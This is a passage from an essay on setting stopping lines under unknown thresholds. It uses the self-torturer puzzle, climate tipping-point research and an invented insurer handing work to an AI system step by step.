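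Someone who agrees with them can decide where to stop by choosing a total risk instead. Managers who would accept at most a 10% chance of losing the ability to go back would stop after ten handovers. This method is better when no amount of savings could make up for the loss, but the 10% is also a choice, like the 67% in the calculation by Aengenheyster and colleagues.

In *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (University of Reading, 2026), the philosopher Luke Elson defends choosing a stopping point even when nearby ones would be just as reasonable. People aim for eight hours of sleep rather than seven hours and 55 minutes, and governments chose a limit of 2°C for global warming. The reasons for choosing roughly these numbers are too vague to rule out slightly different ones. Elson would accept an occasional ache in the arm for £50,000 but thinks it would be just as reasonable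 to stop at £40,000 or £60,000. Elson argues that people should still stick to an agreed climate target, even though it could have been a bit higher or lower.

### Moving the line by one step

When the insurer reaches its line at 34, one more handover would cost it only $200 on average. A manager can truthfully argue that 35 would be as good a line as 34, and next year someone else can argue the same for 36. If this continues to 68, the insurer will have lost everything it gained from the first 34 handovers. Budolfson notes that any stopping point faces this challenge, including a planned one.

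The managers can answer that they knew all this when they drew the line. They could have made the same argument for 35 then, and for every number after it, so it gives them no new reason to move the line now. New information could give them one. Budolfson points out that the self-torturer may find the pain easier to live with than he expected, and that he should then be able to change his plan. Similarly, a withdrawal test might show that the insurer's staff recover their skills twice as fast as the managers assumed.

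A workable rule is to move the line only when the managers learn something new about the staff, the AI system or the cost of going back. The expected savings from the next handover are not a reason to move it, because the original calculation already included them, but an unexpected rise in those savings is. The managers should also move the line back when they get bad news.

Tenenbaum and Raffman are right that someone who planned to stop at 25 and actually stops at 26 has done nothing foolish. But they assume he controls all the later choices and can see that 26 is acceptable. In a company, somebody else may make the next choice. They also describe an amnesiac self-torturer, who forgets the earlier steps, blames his pain on an accident and doesn't expect another offer. Each of his choices seems rational, but he still ends up in agony. A company that replaces its managers every few years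 is in a similar position unless somebody records how many steps it has taken and why it meant to stop.

People can also make a line harder to cross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who keeps putting off saving for retirement. She might join a programme that pays part of her salary into a fund, charges her for early withdrawals and requires a month's notice to leave. The insurer could require a year's notice for any handover past the line, or sign a contract for training assessors that is expensive to cancel. The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested letting one action stand for all the others like it. A manager who follows this advice would treat the 35th handover as a decision to make all 100.

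A line is useful only if people notice when they cross it, and the way they keep records can help them notice. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) showed some people whether a lake had frozen each winter and showed others temperatures. Both records reflected equivalent trends of gradual warming, but people who saw the yes-or-no record thought climate change had had a greater impact. Follow-up experiments suggested that this record gave them the impression of a sudden shift.

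In the invented withdrawal tests, the insurer's team took 6, 8, 11, 15 and 20 weeks to get back to the old standard. If the managers ask each year whether the team got there within ten weeks, the answers are yes, yes, no, no and no, and the change is hard to miss. If they ask whether it got there within 52 weeks, the longest they can accept, all five answers are yes and they get no warning. They should therefore set the cutoff well below the limit. They should also keep the original figures, which show a gradual rise, so that they don't mistake the change from yes to no for evidence of a real threshold.

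### When several people must stay below an unknown threshold

An unknown threshold is harder to avoid when several people have to cooperate. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in which groups had to contribute enough to avert a shared loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), they found that groups cooperated well when they knew how much they had to contribute, even if they were unsure how large the loss would be. Cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

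An example with ten farms around a lake shows why. Each farm can cut its phosphorus by one unit for $10,000, and each loses $50,000 if the lake turns murky. If everyone knows that ten units are enough and nine farms have made their cuts, the tenth farm pays $10,000 to save $50,000. If the number of units needed is instead equally likely to be anything from 1 to 20, each cut lowers the risk by five percentage points. That is worth $25,000 to the ten farms together but only $2,500 to the farm that pays for the cut, so that farm has no selfish reason to make it.

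Knowing the threshold more precisely can restore the incentive, but only if the remaining uncertainty is small enough. If the farms know that the lake needs between 9 and 11 units, the tenth cut lowers the risk by a third and is worth almost $17,000 to the farm that makes it. With five possible values instead of three, the cut is worth exactly what it costs. Barrett and Dannenberg found a similar dividing line in *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points* (2014). Groups often avoided the threshold when the uncertainty was small but almost always crossed it when the uncertainty was large. An early-warning signal that only narrows a very wide range to a fairly wide one may therefore change nobody's behaviour.

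An agreed line doesn't solve this problem by itself, because the lake doesn't react when a farm crosses the line. The farms would have to add a penalty. If each farm paid an $8,000 deposit and lost it by failing to make its cut, the cut would be worth $10,500 to the farm, slightly more than it costs.

In *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action*, Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) also doubt that uncertain thresholds make people act, but for different reasons. They argue that people are more likely to prepare for threats that seem certain and close, and that governments tend to change policy after visible crises such as floods and heat waves. A tipping point is abstract, and people may not recognise it even as it happens. They acknowledge that there is little direct evidence. In one experiment, people who read about tipping points were no more or less likely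 to think climate change was controllable than people who read about gradual warming.

Their case against using tipping points to set targets is stronger. If scientists knew that disaster would begin at exactly 1.50°C of warming, stopping at 1.49°C might be worth enormous effort. But one review put the threshold for the Atlantic overturning circulation anywhere between 1.4°C and 8°C. In some climate models, the circulation collapses in one run but not in another with the same emissions, so there may be no exact threshold.

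Kopp and colleagues still think precise targets such as 1.5°C can be valuable milestones, as long as everyone understands that people chose them to limit the total harm. They cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which participants in climate negotiations often confused the agreed targets with physical tipping points. If the public makes the same mistake and nothing dramatic happens at 1.5°C, people may stop believing later warnings or decide it is already too late to act.

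The insurer should be equally careful about how it describes its limit. If the managers tell the staff that the company can never go back after 34 handovers, and the 35th passes without incident, the staff will have less reason to believe the next warning. The managers can avoid this by saying that they chose 34 because they don't know where the danger lies, since an uneventful 35th handover wouldn't prove them wrong.
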